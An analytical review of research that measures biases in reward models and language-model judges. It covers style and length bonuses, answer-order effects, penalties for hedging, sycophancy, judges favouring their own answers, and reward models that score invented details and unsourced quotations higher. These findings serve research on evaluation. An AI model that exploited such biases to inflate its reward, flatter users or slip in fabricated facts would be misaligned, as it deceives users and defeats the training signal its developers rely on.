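Every comparison has one right and one wrong answer, so a reward model that ignored style should do about equally well on all three. In one example, the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave a reward of 4.48 to a correct one-sentence answer saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered the reward only to 4.47. Adding seven words about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised the reward to 4.66.

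The table shows three reward models that Liu and colleagues tested in 2024 and a newer one, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B. The newer model's scores come from *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, which also uses RM-Bench to evaluate a correction to individual neurons. The paper describes the model as the best on another benchmark, RewardBench, in December 2025.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
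|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.76% | 79.69% | 52.40% |

When the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style, the 70B model does barely better than chance. SOLAR, a chat model that Liu and colleagues used as a reward model, by contrast does best when the correct answer is plainer. Small differences between the two papers' scores mean little, because the papers report Hard scores of 43.3% and 49.8% for the same older reward model, FsfairX.

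### Missed errors can look like a style bias

A reward model can show a large gap between Easy and Hard without overvaluing style. Suppose a model gives style exactly the weight it deserves and gives correctness far more weight than style, but fails to detect the error on half the prompts. On those prompts it treats the two answers as equally correct and picks the more elaborate one, so it gets all of the Easy comparisons right, half of the Normal ones and none of the Hard ones. On the other prompts it gets every comparison right. It would score 100% on Easy, 75% on Normal and 50% on Hard, not far from the 70B model's 93%, 80% and 52%.

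The results by subject fit this explanation. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B averaged 95.7% on safety, where a refusal is easy to tell from a harmful answer. It averaged only 60.6% on maths and 54.5% on code, where errors can be subtle, and its Hard scores there were 28.4% and 30.7%. But an excessive bonus for style would also lower accuracy most where errors are hard to detect, so these figures can't distinguish between the two explanations. In either case, a developer who trained a language model on these rewards would risk teaching it to write polished wrong answers. Hard accuracy is useful for detecting that risk, but it doesn't reliably show how much the reward model overvalues style.

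The three styles also differ in more than presentation. In the general-knowledge prompts, the short correct answers average 40 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and the detailed plain ones average 351, so the detailed answers must contain more information. Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o to remove the Markdown without altering the content, but the correct safety answers shrank from 385 tokens to 172, more than the loss of formatting symbols is likely to explain. The Normal comparisons don't always match length either. In general knowledge, the detailed plain incorrect answers average 406 tokens, 55 more than the correct ones.

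(*RM-Bench* gives the number of general-knowledge prompts as 183 in its text and 129 in its statistics. Only the smaller number fits the total of about 1,330 prompts that *AdaJudge* (2026) reports.)

### Length, answer order, hedging and agreement

Fein and colleagues ran separate tests for several biases on five reward models. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one comes from the research institute AllenAI, and the fifth is an older model based on DeBERTa.

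To test the effect of length, they used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempted each problem 100 times, and they selected one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words). They then asked the same model to make the correct solution at least two to three times longer while keeping its answer, which raised its average to 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the correct solution to the incorrect one. The last column shows the gap after a correction that the next subsection explains.

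| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution | Gap (points) | Gap after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 | +0.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 | −3.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 | −3.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 | −6.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 | −5.5 |

DeBERTa's accuracy is 83.7% when the correct solution is verbose but no better than chance when the solutions have similar lengths, so it is mostly just scoring the longer one higher. The AllenAI model has the reverse problem and scores an incorrect solution above a verbose correct one 44% of the time. These are real mistakes, because even a reader who hates padding should want the correct solution. However, verbosity may not explain all of them, since the small language model that lengthened the solutions may have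 added faulty explanations, even where the final answer stayed right.

Fein and colleagues tested the effect of answer order by moving the correct option around in the list of choices. In one version of the test, the scored answer had the same wording each time, and only its position in the question's list changed. DeBERTa's accuracy on GSM8K differed by 37.2 percentage points between the first and last positions. Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy differed by 24.3 points on GSM8K but by zero on BigBench, a collection of varied reasoning tasks.

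Their test for overconfidence adds "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to an answer. The hedge leaves correctness unchanged but makes a right answer slightly worse and a wrong answer better, so Fein and colleagues specified how the four versions should rank:

r(C) ≥ r(C+U) ≥ r(I+U) ≥ r(I)

On average, adding a hedge to the correct answer made the reward models prefer it to an unhedged incorrect answer 22.6 percentage points less often. On multiple-choice GSM8K questions, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred a wrong answer with a hedge to the same answer without one only 0.7% of the time. The hedge improves a wrong answer, so no reasonable weight on directness can justify preferring the unhedged version.

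The sycophancy experiment added a user's suggestion to the question, such as "I think the answer is" followed by one of the options. It included only questions that the reward model got right without a suggestion, since deferring to the user could be sensible when the model doesn't have the answer.

| Reward model | Agrees with an incorrect suggestion | Agrees with a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
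| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

The last column is a control, much like the paraphrases Yang and colleagues used. Every reward model had answered all of its questions correctly before the suggestion was added, so a correct suggestion should change nothing. It left the AllenAI model almost unaffected, so that model's 58.3% is strong evidence that it follows the user. DeBERTa failed on about 40% of its questions even when the user suggested the right answer. Any extra sentence seems to disrupt it, so its 63.3% may not be mainly sycophancy.

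### What the correction removed

Fein and colleagues tried to remove these biases without retraining. Just before a reward model outputs its score, it represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, h. For length, they averaged h over verbose correct solutions, subtracted the average over concise correct solutions, and scaled the difference to length 1. The result, p, is the direction in which h tends to move when a solution becomes more verbose. They then replaced h with

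h − α(p · h)p

where α sets the strength. At full strength, α = 1, nothing is left of h in the direction p. If h were (3, 4) and p were (1, 0), the corrected list would be (0, 4).

This worked well for length in four of the five models, but the small improvement for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant. A similar correction reduced the average penalty for hedging from 22.6 percentage points to about zero. The correction for answer order helped DeBERTa most, cutting its difference from 37.2 points to 8.7, but left Skywork-Llama-8B with 19.1 of its 24.3 points. With the length, order and hedging corrections combined, average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. Removing the length direction also didn't damage the choice of answers when the researchers used the reward models to pick the best of 64 solutions to new GSM8K problems.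 The share of correct picks rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

The hedging correction also removed some preferences that the models should have kept. Before the correction, Skywork-Llama-8B always preferred the direct correct answer to the hedged one on the multiple-choice GSM8K questions it ranked correctly, because a correct ranking requires that preference. After the correction, it did so only 59.9% of the time. The length correction could also remove useful preferences, because p reflects everything that changed when the language model expanded a solution, including any useful explanation.

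The correction failed for sycophancy. In Skywork-Qwen-8B, it cut agreement with incorrect suggestions on BigBench from 36.5% to 16.0%, but on questions the model got wrong on its own, it also cut agreement with correct suggestions from 57.0% to 16.8%. For the AllenAI model on multiple-choice GSM8K questions, agreement with incorrect suggestions rose from 75.6% to 88.7%. Fein and colleagues conclude that the direction for agreeing with the user overlaps with useful information.

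They also report that reward models favour or penalise the styles of particular language models, but this test doesn't hold correctness fixed. They measured how likely each of ten language models was to write a given answer, compared with the other nine, and correlated this with the reward over 4,800 answers. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. Differences in answer quality could explain these correlations, so they are much weaker evidence of bias than the results of the other tests.

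### Judges that favour their own answers

Researchers have studied a similar preference more carefully in language models that act as judges, which may favour their own answers. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) describes self-preference as a judge rating its own text higher when human annotators consider the texts equally good. Strong models often write better answers, so a judge that usually picks its own answers may be right.

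Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used maths, factual and programming questions to separate deserved from undeserved self-preference. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models, seeing each pair in both orders. The researchers then looked at pairs with exactly one correct answer and calculated two rates:

- Legitimate self-preference is the share of the judge's votes for itself in which its own answer was the correct one.
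- Harmful self-preference is the share of cases with a wrong answer from the judge and a right one from the other model in which the judge still voted for itself.

On the maths problems, about 97% of the votes that Qwen2.5-72B cast for itself in such pairs were legitimate, but its harmful rate was 86.2%. Both figures can hold because it was seldom wrong when its opponent was right. The harmful rate is less alarming than it looks, because it is an average over seven opponents, and the 100% rates against five of them probably come from only a few cases. Most of those five were weak models that could rarely have solved a problem that Qwen2.5-72B got wrong. Against GPT-4o the rate was 53.3%.

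Chen and colleagues' design has the same weakness as the Hard score in RM-Bench. A judge that got a problem wrong may also be unable to recognise the right answer, and could vote for a wrong one whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. They kept the question and the correct opponent but replaced the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer from another model. Self-preference is then the difference between two probabilities:

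P(judge votes for its own wrong answer) − P(judge votes for another model's wrong answer)

On the maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers 54.1% of the time on average and for other models' wrong answers about 34% of the time, a difference of 20.0 points. Llama-3.1-8B showed no self-preference. It voted for its own wrong answers 32.9% of the time, which was 4.7 points less often than it voted for other models' wrong answers.

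Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies in this way, with 37,448 comparisons in total. The control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original method would have measured, and about half the results were no longer statistically significant. Some self-preference remained, especially in larger models. On the factual questions, Llama-3.3-70B still favoured its own wrong answers by 23.3 points.

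The control also casts doubt on a proposed remedy for self-preference, which is to have judges reason before voting. Chen and colleagues had found that judges favoured their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned first. For Qwen2.5-32B on maths, the rate fell from 71.0% to 56.2%, and to 34.6% in a reasoning model built on the same base. With the control, Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning helped inconsistently and sometimes increased self-preference, particularly in Qwen models. Reasoning may mainly help a judge find the right answer, which would reduce its votes for all wrong answers, not just its own.

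Two wrong answers can differ in quality, since one may contain a slip in the last line and the other may be nonsense. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and got consistent but less precise results. For open-ended tasks such as translation and summarising, they had no answer key, so they used other language models to determine which answer was worse.

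Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, held human ratings fixed instead of correctness, which let them cover more of what makes an answer good. Nine language models answered 596 prompts, and three trained annotators rated every answer on six qualities, including completeness, conciseness and factual accuracy. The same nine models also rated the answers. Leaving out terms for the quality being rated and for favouring models from the same family, the researchers fitted

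judge's rating = constant + β × human rating + γ × (1 if the judge wrote the answer, otherwise 0)

separately allowing each judge its own constant, β and γ. The constant allows for lenient judges, β is how closely the judge follows the human ratings, and γ is its self-preference. In their illustration, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25, so an answer that people rate at 0.5 gets 0.65 from the judge if it wrote the answer and 0.4 if another model did. They found positive self-preference in the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost none in two earlier Claude models, and a negative value for Llama 3 8B.

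Noise in the human ratings can make this regression count quality as self-preference. Suppose a judge's own answers are better by 0.4 points on average, and the judge rates every answer perfectly. If noise in the human ratings lowers the estimated β from 1 to 0.5, the regression attributes only 0.2 of that advantage to quality and counts the other 0.2 as self-preference. All three annotators gave the same rating 81% of the time, but their agreement was modest by a standard measure that corrects for chance (0.28, where 1 is perfect). Averaging their ratings reduces the noise but doesn't remove it.

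### What an answer key leaves out

Two correct proofs can differ in clarity. One might take eight lines and skip a step that most students need, while the other takes twenty lines and includes it. Both would get full marks under an answer key, but the longer proof is better for a student. If a reward model scores it higher, the difference in quality may explain the entire preference.

Here k is the quality that an attribute adds. Holding correctness fixed removes only the part of k that comes from being right, so the measured effect still includes any value the extra step has for the student.

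The design is therefore enough to identify bias when an attribute can't affect quality except through correctness. Option order is the clearest case, because changing it leaves each answer, and so its quality, the same. Authorship is nearly as clear, since an answer isn't better because the judge wrote it, but researchers can't change the author without also changing the text. To separate the effect of authorship from that of the text, they need closely matched answers and a control like Roytburg and colleagues'.

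An answer key can show that a reward model is wrong to score an incorrect answer above a correct one, whether the incorrect answer agrees with the user or is stated with confidence. But it can't determine how much reward a correct answer should lose for an unnecessary hedge, or how politely an answer should correct the user.

Length, detail and formatting remain the hardest cases because they can make a correct answer easier to follow or more useful. The experiments can show that a reward model gives these attributes more weight than correctness, as several of the models do, but they can't show how large the bonus for these attributes should be, or that it should be zero.

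Correctness can be too narrow a measure of quality, even in maths. Chen and colleagues checked only the final answer, so a solution with two errors that cancel out counts as correct. A reward model would score lower for preferring a well-reasoned solution with a slip in the last line, although a teacher might prefer that solution too.

A bias measured on questions with checkable answers may differ on other prompts. A condolence letter has no answer key, and its ideal length has little to do with that of a maths solution. Fein and colleagues found that for open-ended prompts, it mattered which examples they used to build their correction. For the best-of-64 test on AlpacaEval's everyday requests, they built a new length correction from similar requests instead of reusing the one from GSM8K.

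## Experiments that use a second judge as the standard of quality

When there is no answer key, a researcher can ask a second evaluator which of two versions is better. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy did this in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, using the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge. They counted an attribute as a bias if adding it raised the average reward but the judge preferred the version with it less than half the time. They had a language model propose the attributes so that they could find biases nobody had suspected. They tested Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2 when they wrote the paper in February 2026.

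### How the search works

The researchers wrote 20 topics by hand, including Python debugging, dream interpretation and requests to confirm a conspiracy theory, and had language models write prompts for each. The search then had four steps:

1. Six open language models answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. A language model reads several scored answers to the same prompt and proposes features that go with low scores. The researchers reverse the scores beforehand, so these features really go with high reward. The reversal encourages the language model to look for undesirable features.
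3. GPT-5-mini edits answers to add each proposed feature, and the reward model and the judge compare the edited answers with the originals.
4. The search discards the weakest candidates. A language model writes four variations on each survivor, and these go back to step 3.

The researchers didn't tell the language model in step 2 that it was looking for reward model biases, because it might have listed the ones it knew from published research. Each topic went through five rounds and 320 candidates. With the same number of candidates, five rounds did better than three, and three did better than one, but the researchers ran each version only once.

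The researchers tested the surviving candidates on new prompts with three rewriters from different companies: GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. A candidate had to pass a significance test for both the reward model and the judge, corrected for the number of candidates. They then merged near-duplicates by hand and removed attributes that they thought people wouldn't mind. This left 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics.

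The final test used a third set of prompts. For each evaluator, the researchers calculated one p-value per rewriter, doubled the middle one and multiplied the result by 17, the number of candidates. A result below 0.01 means the effect probably holds for at least two of the three rewriters, so it can't come from one rewriter's habits alone.

### What the pairs hold fixed

Wang and colleagues instruct the rewriter to make a minimal edit and keep all other attributes the same. By default, the only attributes they list are length, style and tone. They added factual content to the list when they tested formatting, but not in the main search, and no version mentions quality. An edit can therefore make the answer better or worse, and they use the judge to determine which.

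If the judge is right that the attribute makes answers worse but the reward still rises, the attribute has a direct effect on reward, even though the experiment didn't hold quality fixed. The measured rise is a lower bound on the bias, at least in the earlier linear model, because the bias also has to make up for the loss of quality. We don't need to know how much quality fell to get this bound.

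The test is known to miss undeserved bonuses for attributes that the judge doesn't dislike, and this happened with at least one of the 17 candidates. Ending an answer about Python with "Hope this helps!" raised the reward by about 0.9 with every rewriter, and the judge's win rate was 0.50 each time. The phrase adds nothing to the code, so most of the 0.9 is probably bias, but the test doesn't detect it.

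The pairs don't always hold length fixed either. Many of the original answers were short refusals. In one printed pair, the original is "I can't help with that." The edited version adds a suggestion to speak with a mental health professional if the topic is causing distress, lengthening the answer from 5 words to 18. The reward might have risen because of the suggestion, or because any extra sentence makes a refusal less curt. Adding a different sentence of the same length would help separate the two explanations.

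To save money, the researchers used the original answer as the version without the attribute, so they rewrote each answer only once. This leaves in the off-target changes that RATE is designed to cancel. Some originals also already had the attribute. For example, about a third of the sampled answers on conspiracy theories affirmed the user's vigilance before editing, so many of those pairs didn't differ as intended. However, GPT-5-mini, which made some of the edits itself, gave at least 95% of each rewriter's edits a score of 9 or 10 out of 10 for changing only the target attribute.

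The naive measure in the paper's appendix, which uses no edited pairs, may be confounded here by model size, because the six models that wrote the answers range from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. If the largest model suggests professional help more often and also writes better answers, the measured effect of the suggestion will include the effect of everything else that model does well. Step 2 of the search relies on the same kind of comparison, but only to find candidates, which the edited pairs then test.

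### What the search found

Ten of the 17 candidates were significant for both evaluators. The three numbers in each cell are for edits by GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, in that order.

| Topic | Attribute added | Change in reward | Judge's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up events | An unsourced quotation from a named official or agency | 1.29, 1.24, 1.10 | 0.18, 0.14, 0.08 |
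| The model's consciousness | Explanations of technical terms in brackets | 2.16, 1.47, 1.54 | 0.36, 0.39, 0.26 |
| The model's consciousness | A claim to learn continuously | 0.84, 0.95, 0.57 | 0.12, 0.11, 0.12 |
| Political opinions | An opening that promises objective analysis | 1.16, 1.33, 1.32 | 0.36, 0.41, 0.40 |
| Political opinions | Triple spaces between words | 1.27, 1.20, 1.00 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 |
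| Conspiracy theories | Praise for vigilance as responsible scepticism | 0.24, 1.05, 0.39 | 0.22, 0.36, 0.09 |
| Conspiracy theories | A suggestion to see a mental health professional if distressed | 2.80, 3.20, 2.46 | 0.21, 0.26, 0.17 |
| Conspiracy theories | Encouragement to gather evidence | 1.73, 2.08, −0.17 | 0.32, 0.55, 0.11 |
| Unethical behaviour | A checklist for reporting the behaviour | 2.07, 1.77, 0.58 | 0.12, 0.33, 0.16 |
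| Unethical behaviour | Common mistakes that get people caught | 1.87, 1.57, 0.12 | 0.23, 0.57, 0.21 |

Encouragement to gather evidence shouldn't really count as a bias. The reward model favoured it in edits by GPT-5-mini and Haiku, and the judge disfavoured it in edits by GPT-5-mini and Grok, so only GPT-5-mini's edits meet both halves of the definition. The attribute passed because the researchers tested the two evaluators separately and didn't require the same two rewriters to support both results.

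Using three rewriters caught some false alarms. GPT-5-mini's edits gave the largest reward difference for 12 of the 17 candidates, about twice as many as chance would predict. This may be because the search had selected candidates using that rewriter alone. Long bullet points in ideas for TikTok videos raised the reward by 6.37 when GPT-5-mini wrote them, but only by 0.27 and 0.99 with the other two rewriters. That candidate failed the final test for the reward model.

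The researchers were most surprised that triple spaces raised the reward. One of the sampled answers contained a typo, so the language model proposed typographical errors as a candidate. Those lowered the reward, and the next variation, repeated words, lowered it even more. But the filters discard only some candidates in each round, so this series of variations continued long enough to reach "extra spacing" and then "triple spaces", both of which raised the reward.

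The effect of triple spaces depends heavily on the topic. They raised the reward by 2.37 when users asked the model to confirm a conspiracy theory, and lowered it by 3.68 when users asked for a workplace email. The effect was clearly positive on 11 of the 20 topics and clearly negative on 7. The average over all 20 is only 0.07, so a test on a mixture of topics could easily have missed the effect. None of the sampled answers used triple spaces, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may never learn a habit it has almost no chance of trying during training.

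Invented details are more worrying, because language models produce them anyway. The search had found that the reward model gave higher rewards to unsourced quotations in answers about made-up events. In one edit, a fictitious editor called Jane Doe says "That's false." The researchers suspected a broader bias, so they wrote an attribute themselves and had the rewriter add specific false details that weren't obviously wrong. This raised the reward by 2.52 on average, which corresponds to a 93% chance of being preferred under the Bradley-Terry formula, but the judge preferred the invented version in only 15.6% of pairs. Almost any reasonable standard would count invented facts as a loss of quality, so this result depends very little on the judge.

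The researchers also tested seven formatting features that earlier work had studied. On a broad mixture of 512 prompts, the reward model favoured only bold text, by 0.39, and penalised emojis by 2.20. Lists made almost no difference on those prompts (0.02), but they raised the reward by 2.30 on 64 prompts asking for how-to guides, where bold text raised it by 1.04. The paper gives no judge win rates for these features. A numbered list can make a how-to guide easier to follow, so better quality could explain some or all of the 2.30 increase.

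### What the search could miss

Wang and colleagues planted biases to find out whether the search overlooks them. They made two evaluators from one reward model by adding a bonus for an attribute in one, subtracting the same amount in the other, and adding random noise to both. The three attributes were an opening such as "Sure", section headings and lists. The test covered only step 2, where a language model reads scored answers and proposes candidates.

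The language model often proposed the right attribute even when the noise was much larger than the bonus, although an attribute that barely affects the scores should be hard to find from them. The researchers infer that the language model wasn't only proposing features that separated high scores from low ones. It may have named features that stood out, as headings and lists do to anyone who has read about reward model biases. The test is therefore weak evidence about recall for more unusual attributes.

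How often the attribute appeared in the sampled answers mattered more. The language model did best when some answers had the attribute and others didn't, though the estimates are rough with ten trials per condition. Step 2 can't propose a feature that no answer contains, so an attribute like triple spaces has to emerge from later variations. In this case, that depended on one accidental typo. Wang and colleagues conclude that they probably haven't missed any obvious and widespread biases, but that other biases likely remain.

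### Whose standard decides

Some of the ten attributes are hard to defend. Triple spaces make text harder to read, and a chatbot that falsely claims to learn from every conversation misleads its user. Whether others are defensible depends on what the developer wants. One of these is suggesting a mental health professional when the user is distressed. In one printed example, the user believes that aircraft are spreading chemicals for population control, and a frightened person might find the suggestion kind. In another, the user thinks the rapper Tupac Shakur is alive in Cuba, and the same sentence sounds condescending.

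The judge preferred the suggestion in about a fifth of the pairs, so it counts as a bias under the test. But a developer whose guidelines required the suggestion whenever a user might be distressed would consider at least some of that reward correct. Under the causal definition, developers choose the standard of quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had no access to the standard Skywork's developers had in mind. Similarly, explanations in brackets might help a newcomer, although some of the printed examples, such as "computer program (software algorithm)", wouldn't help anyone.

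The researchers also used their own judgement as a standard, removing by hand any candidates they didn't consider undesirable to people. They reported neither the number removed nor a rule for deciding. This probably made the final list more convincing, but it means the list shows what both the judge and three researchers disliked. Instead of collecting ratings from other people, they printed randomly chosen pairs for readers to check.

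Some filtering of this kind is necessary, because a search for disagreements also collects the judge's mistakes. Suppose a reward model favours 1,000 attributes and is wrong about 100 of them, and the judge misjudges 5% of attributes, whether good or bad. The judge would expose 95 of the 100 biases, but it would also reject 45 of the 900 good attributes. About a third of the 140 reported biases would be the judge's errors.

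The judge, Claude Sonnet, may also have favoured edits by a model from its own family. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a judge can give high scores to such text because both models miss the same errors. Sonnet gave Claude Haiku's edits the highest win rate for 11 of the 17 candidates. For the candidate about common mistakes that get people caught, the win rate was 0.57 with Haiku's edits, compared with 0.23 and 0.21 with the other two models' edits. Haiku may instead have edited more skilfully or written milder versions of harmful content.

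### Biases that the judge and the reward model share

If a harmful attribute raises the scores given by both the reward model and the judge, the test does not detect the bias. In the example of 1,000 attributes, if the judge shared 30 of the reward model's 100 biases, the test would detect at most 70.

Bharadwaj and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that judges and reward models share biases, because they showed the same counterfactual pairs to people, four reward models and three language models acting as judges. People preferred the longer answer in 33.7% of length pairs, and the reward models did in 60.1%. The judges also favoured long and vague answers more than people did. A shared bias goes undetected by the two-evaluator test only if it pushes the judge's win rate to one half or above, so a judge that mildly favours length could still reveal a strong length bias in a reward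 model.

For sycophancy, the judges chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time and the reward models were close to people. With a judge that prefers flattery, the test could never classify flattery as a bias, however strongly a reward model favored it. One of the three judges was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model from the same family as the judge that Wang and colleagues used. The newer model seems less susceptible to flattery, at least on conspiracy theories, since it usually preferred answers that didn't praise the user's vigilance.

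Hedging may be another shared bias. The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested scored correct answers lower when they expressed uncertainty, and *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites a study in which language model judges did the same but people did not. An investigator who tested the attribute "states the answer without hedging" might find that the reward model and the judge both favoured it, and so report no bias.

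Judges can also measure something different from what people mean by a word. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), judges' verbosity ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with answer length, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. People apparently distinguished long answers from wordy ones more than the judges did. The paper points out that adding more judges, or reporting how well they agree, doesn't remove a bias they all share.

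Judges share some biases but not others. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, compared researchers' choices in 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions with the choices of four language models, one of which, Skywork-Critic-70B, is a reward model that gives its verdict in words. All four put more weight than people did on citing a variety of sources and on content that the other answer lacked. But Gemma and Qwen strongly favoured longer answers, while Skywork hardly did. Skywork also penalised a large number of citations much more heavily than people did, while Gemma and Qwen showed no significant preference. These are correlations in existing answers, so they show that the models choose differently, but not how editing an attribute would affect their choices.

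Wang and colleagues expect the choice of judge to make little difference as long as it is capable and aligned. They may be right, but partly for a discouraging reason. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, on sentence-reasoning questions that 100 people had each labelled. With n judges and an average correlation φ between their errors, the number of independent votes that they are worth is

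n / (1 + (n − 1)φ)

The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 sentence questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. On 1,000 preference pairs from RewardBench, a task closer to judging answers, they were equivalent to 2.0 independent judges. The highest correlation on the sentence questions was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies.

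Replacing Claude with another judge might therefore give much the same list of biases, but this would be only weak confirmation. Kohli didn't test reward models that output a score. These models often start as ordinary language models, as Skywork's did, so they could well share some of the judges' errors, but we can't infer the size of the overlap from the correlation among judges.

### Checking the judge against people

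Human checks of judges often report high agreement, which can hide errors that all go in one direction. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether a model's review of a claim had found the claim's specific flaw. One of the paper's authors labelled 100 of the reviews and agreed with the judge on 95. In all five disagreements, the author thought the review had found the flaw and the judge thought it hadn't. Errors like these don't cancel in an average. A judge that was off by 5 percentage points in one direction could make an attribute with a true win rate of 0.52 appear at 0.47 and count as disfavoured. The same error would hardly matter for triple spaces, which have a win rate of 0.02.

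A judge can also be too lenient. *Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues* (2025) found through manual analysis that its judge gave credit for stereotyped or superficial empathy. If a reward model also rewarded stock phrases of sympathy, comparing it with this judge might not reveal the bias.

Human votes are an alternative standard, but they can be very noisy. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three votes per pair and counted a unanimous vote as full agreement and a two-to-one split as two thirds. Their 74.1% agreement rate for sycophancy means that voters were unanimous on only about 22% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected if each voter picked one of the two answers at random. For length, they were unanimous on about 16%. Voters could also choose a tie, which makes unanimity less likely. The human majority's 50% preference for flattery may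 therefore reflect disagreement about most pairs, rather than flattery improving half the answers. For vagueness, where the researchers did the labelling themselves, the votes were unanimous on about 57% of pairs.

*RewardExplainer* uses human preferences as the standard in its search for biases. It starts with pairs in which the reward model and a human preferred different answers, proposes a feature that might explain the reward model's choice, and keeps that explanation only if editing the feature in either direction changes the reward as predicted. This test shows that the feature influences the reward, but the human judged only the original pair, not the edited answers. If the reward model chose a long answer and the human rejected it for a factual error, length could be counted as a bias even though the extra length did no harm. Having people judge the edited pairs would fix this, and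 would be feasible for a list as short as the 17 candidates.

People also share some of the models' weaknesses. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier work in which fake references and rich formatting swayed human judges as well as language models. A person who doesn't realize that Jane Doe and her newspaper are made up may find the invented quotation persuasive, so human judgments of that attribute are useful only if the judges can look up the facts.

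## Statistical and internal adjustments that hold the attribute fixed

Another approach starts from answers that already have scores and estimates what the scores would be if every answer had the same length or the same amount of bold text. This takes less work than editing answers or collecting second opinions. It needs no new answers and no retraining, and it is popular for leaderboards as well as reward models. However, it holds the attribute fixed to estimate how much the rest of the answer contributes to reward, whereas bias is defined as the attribute's effect on reward with quality held fixed.

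In the worked-example case, Q = A + C and R = Q + 0.5A, so R = 1.5A + C. Setting A to the same value for every answer makes 1.5A constant, so only C affects the comparison. This removes the bias of 0.5, but also the 1 point that the worked example added to quality.

Removing an attribute's real value can do more harm than removing its undeserved bonus does good. Suppose an answer with a worked example has C = 2 and a quality of 3, and a rival answer has no example. The rival is better if its C is above 3. The original reward model prefers the rival only if its C is above 3.5, so it makes a mistake when the rival's C is between 3 and 3.5, a range of width b. With A held fixed, the model prefers the rival whenever its C is above 2, so it makes a mistake when the rival's C is between 2 and 3, a range of width k. If rivals are spread evenly over these ranges, holding the attribute fixed is better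 than doing nothing only when the undeserved bonus b is larger than the real value k, and it is exactly right only when k = 0.

### Predicting the win rate at equal length

AlpacaEval's judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, compares a language model's answers with those of a baseline model on each of the benchmark's instructions. The model's win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers its answer. Developers could raise this number by making their models wordier, so Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted this regression to the judge's preferences:

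P(model m beats baseline b on instruction x) = σ(θ_m − θ_b + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)γ_x)

The first two terms are the general strengths of the model and the baseline. ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the effect of length, fitted separately for each model. The function tanh levels off at −1 and 1, so extra length matters less and less. The last term allows for instructions that the baseline finds hard. To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero and average over the instructions:

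100 · E[σ(θ_m − θ_b + (ψ_m − ψ_b)γ_x)]

The adjustment made the score much harder to manipulate. One GPT-4 model's win rate was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible. After the adjustment, the figures were 41.9% and 51.6%. An older GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, gained 20 places as its win rate rose from 15.8% to 30.2%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the evidence for an improvement was modest with only 38 models (p = 0.07).

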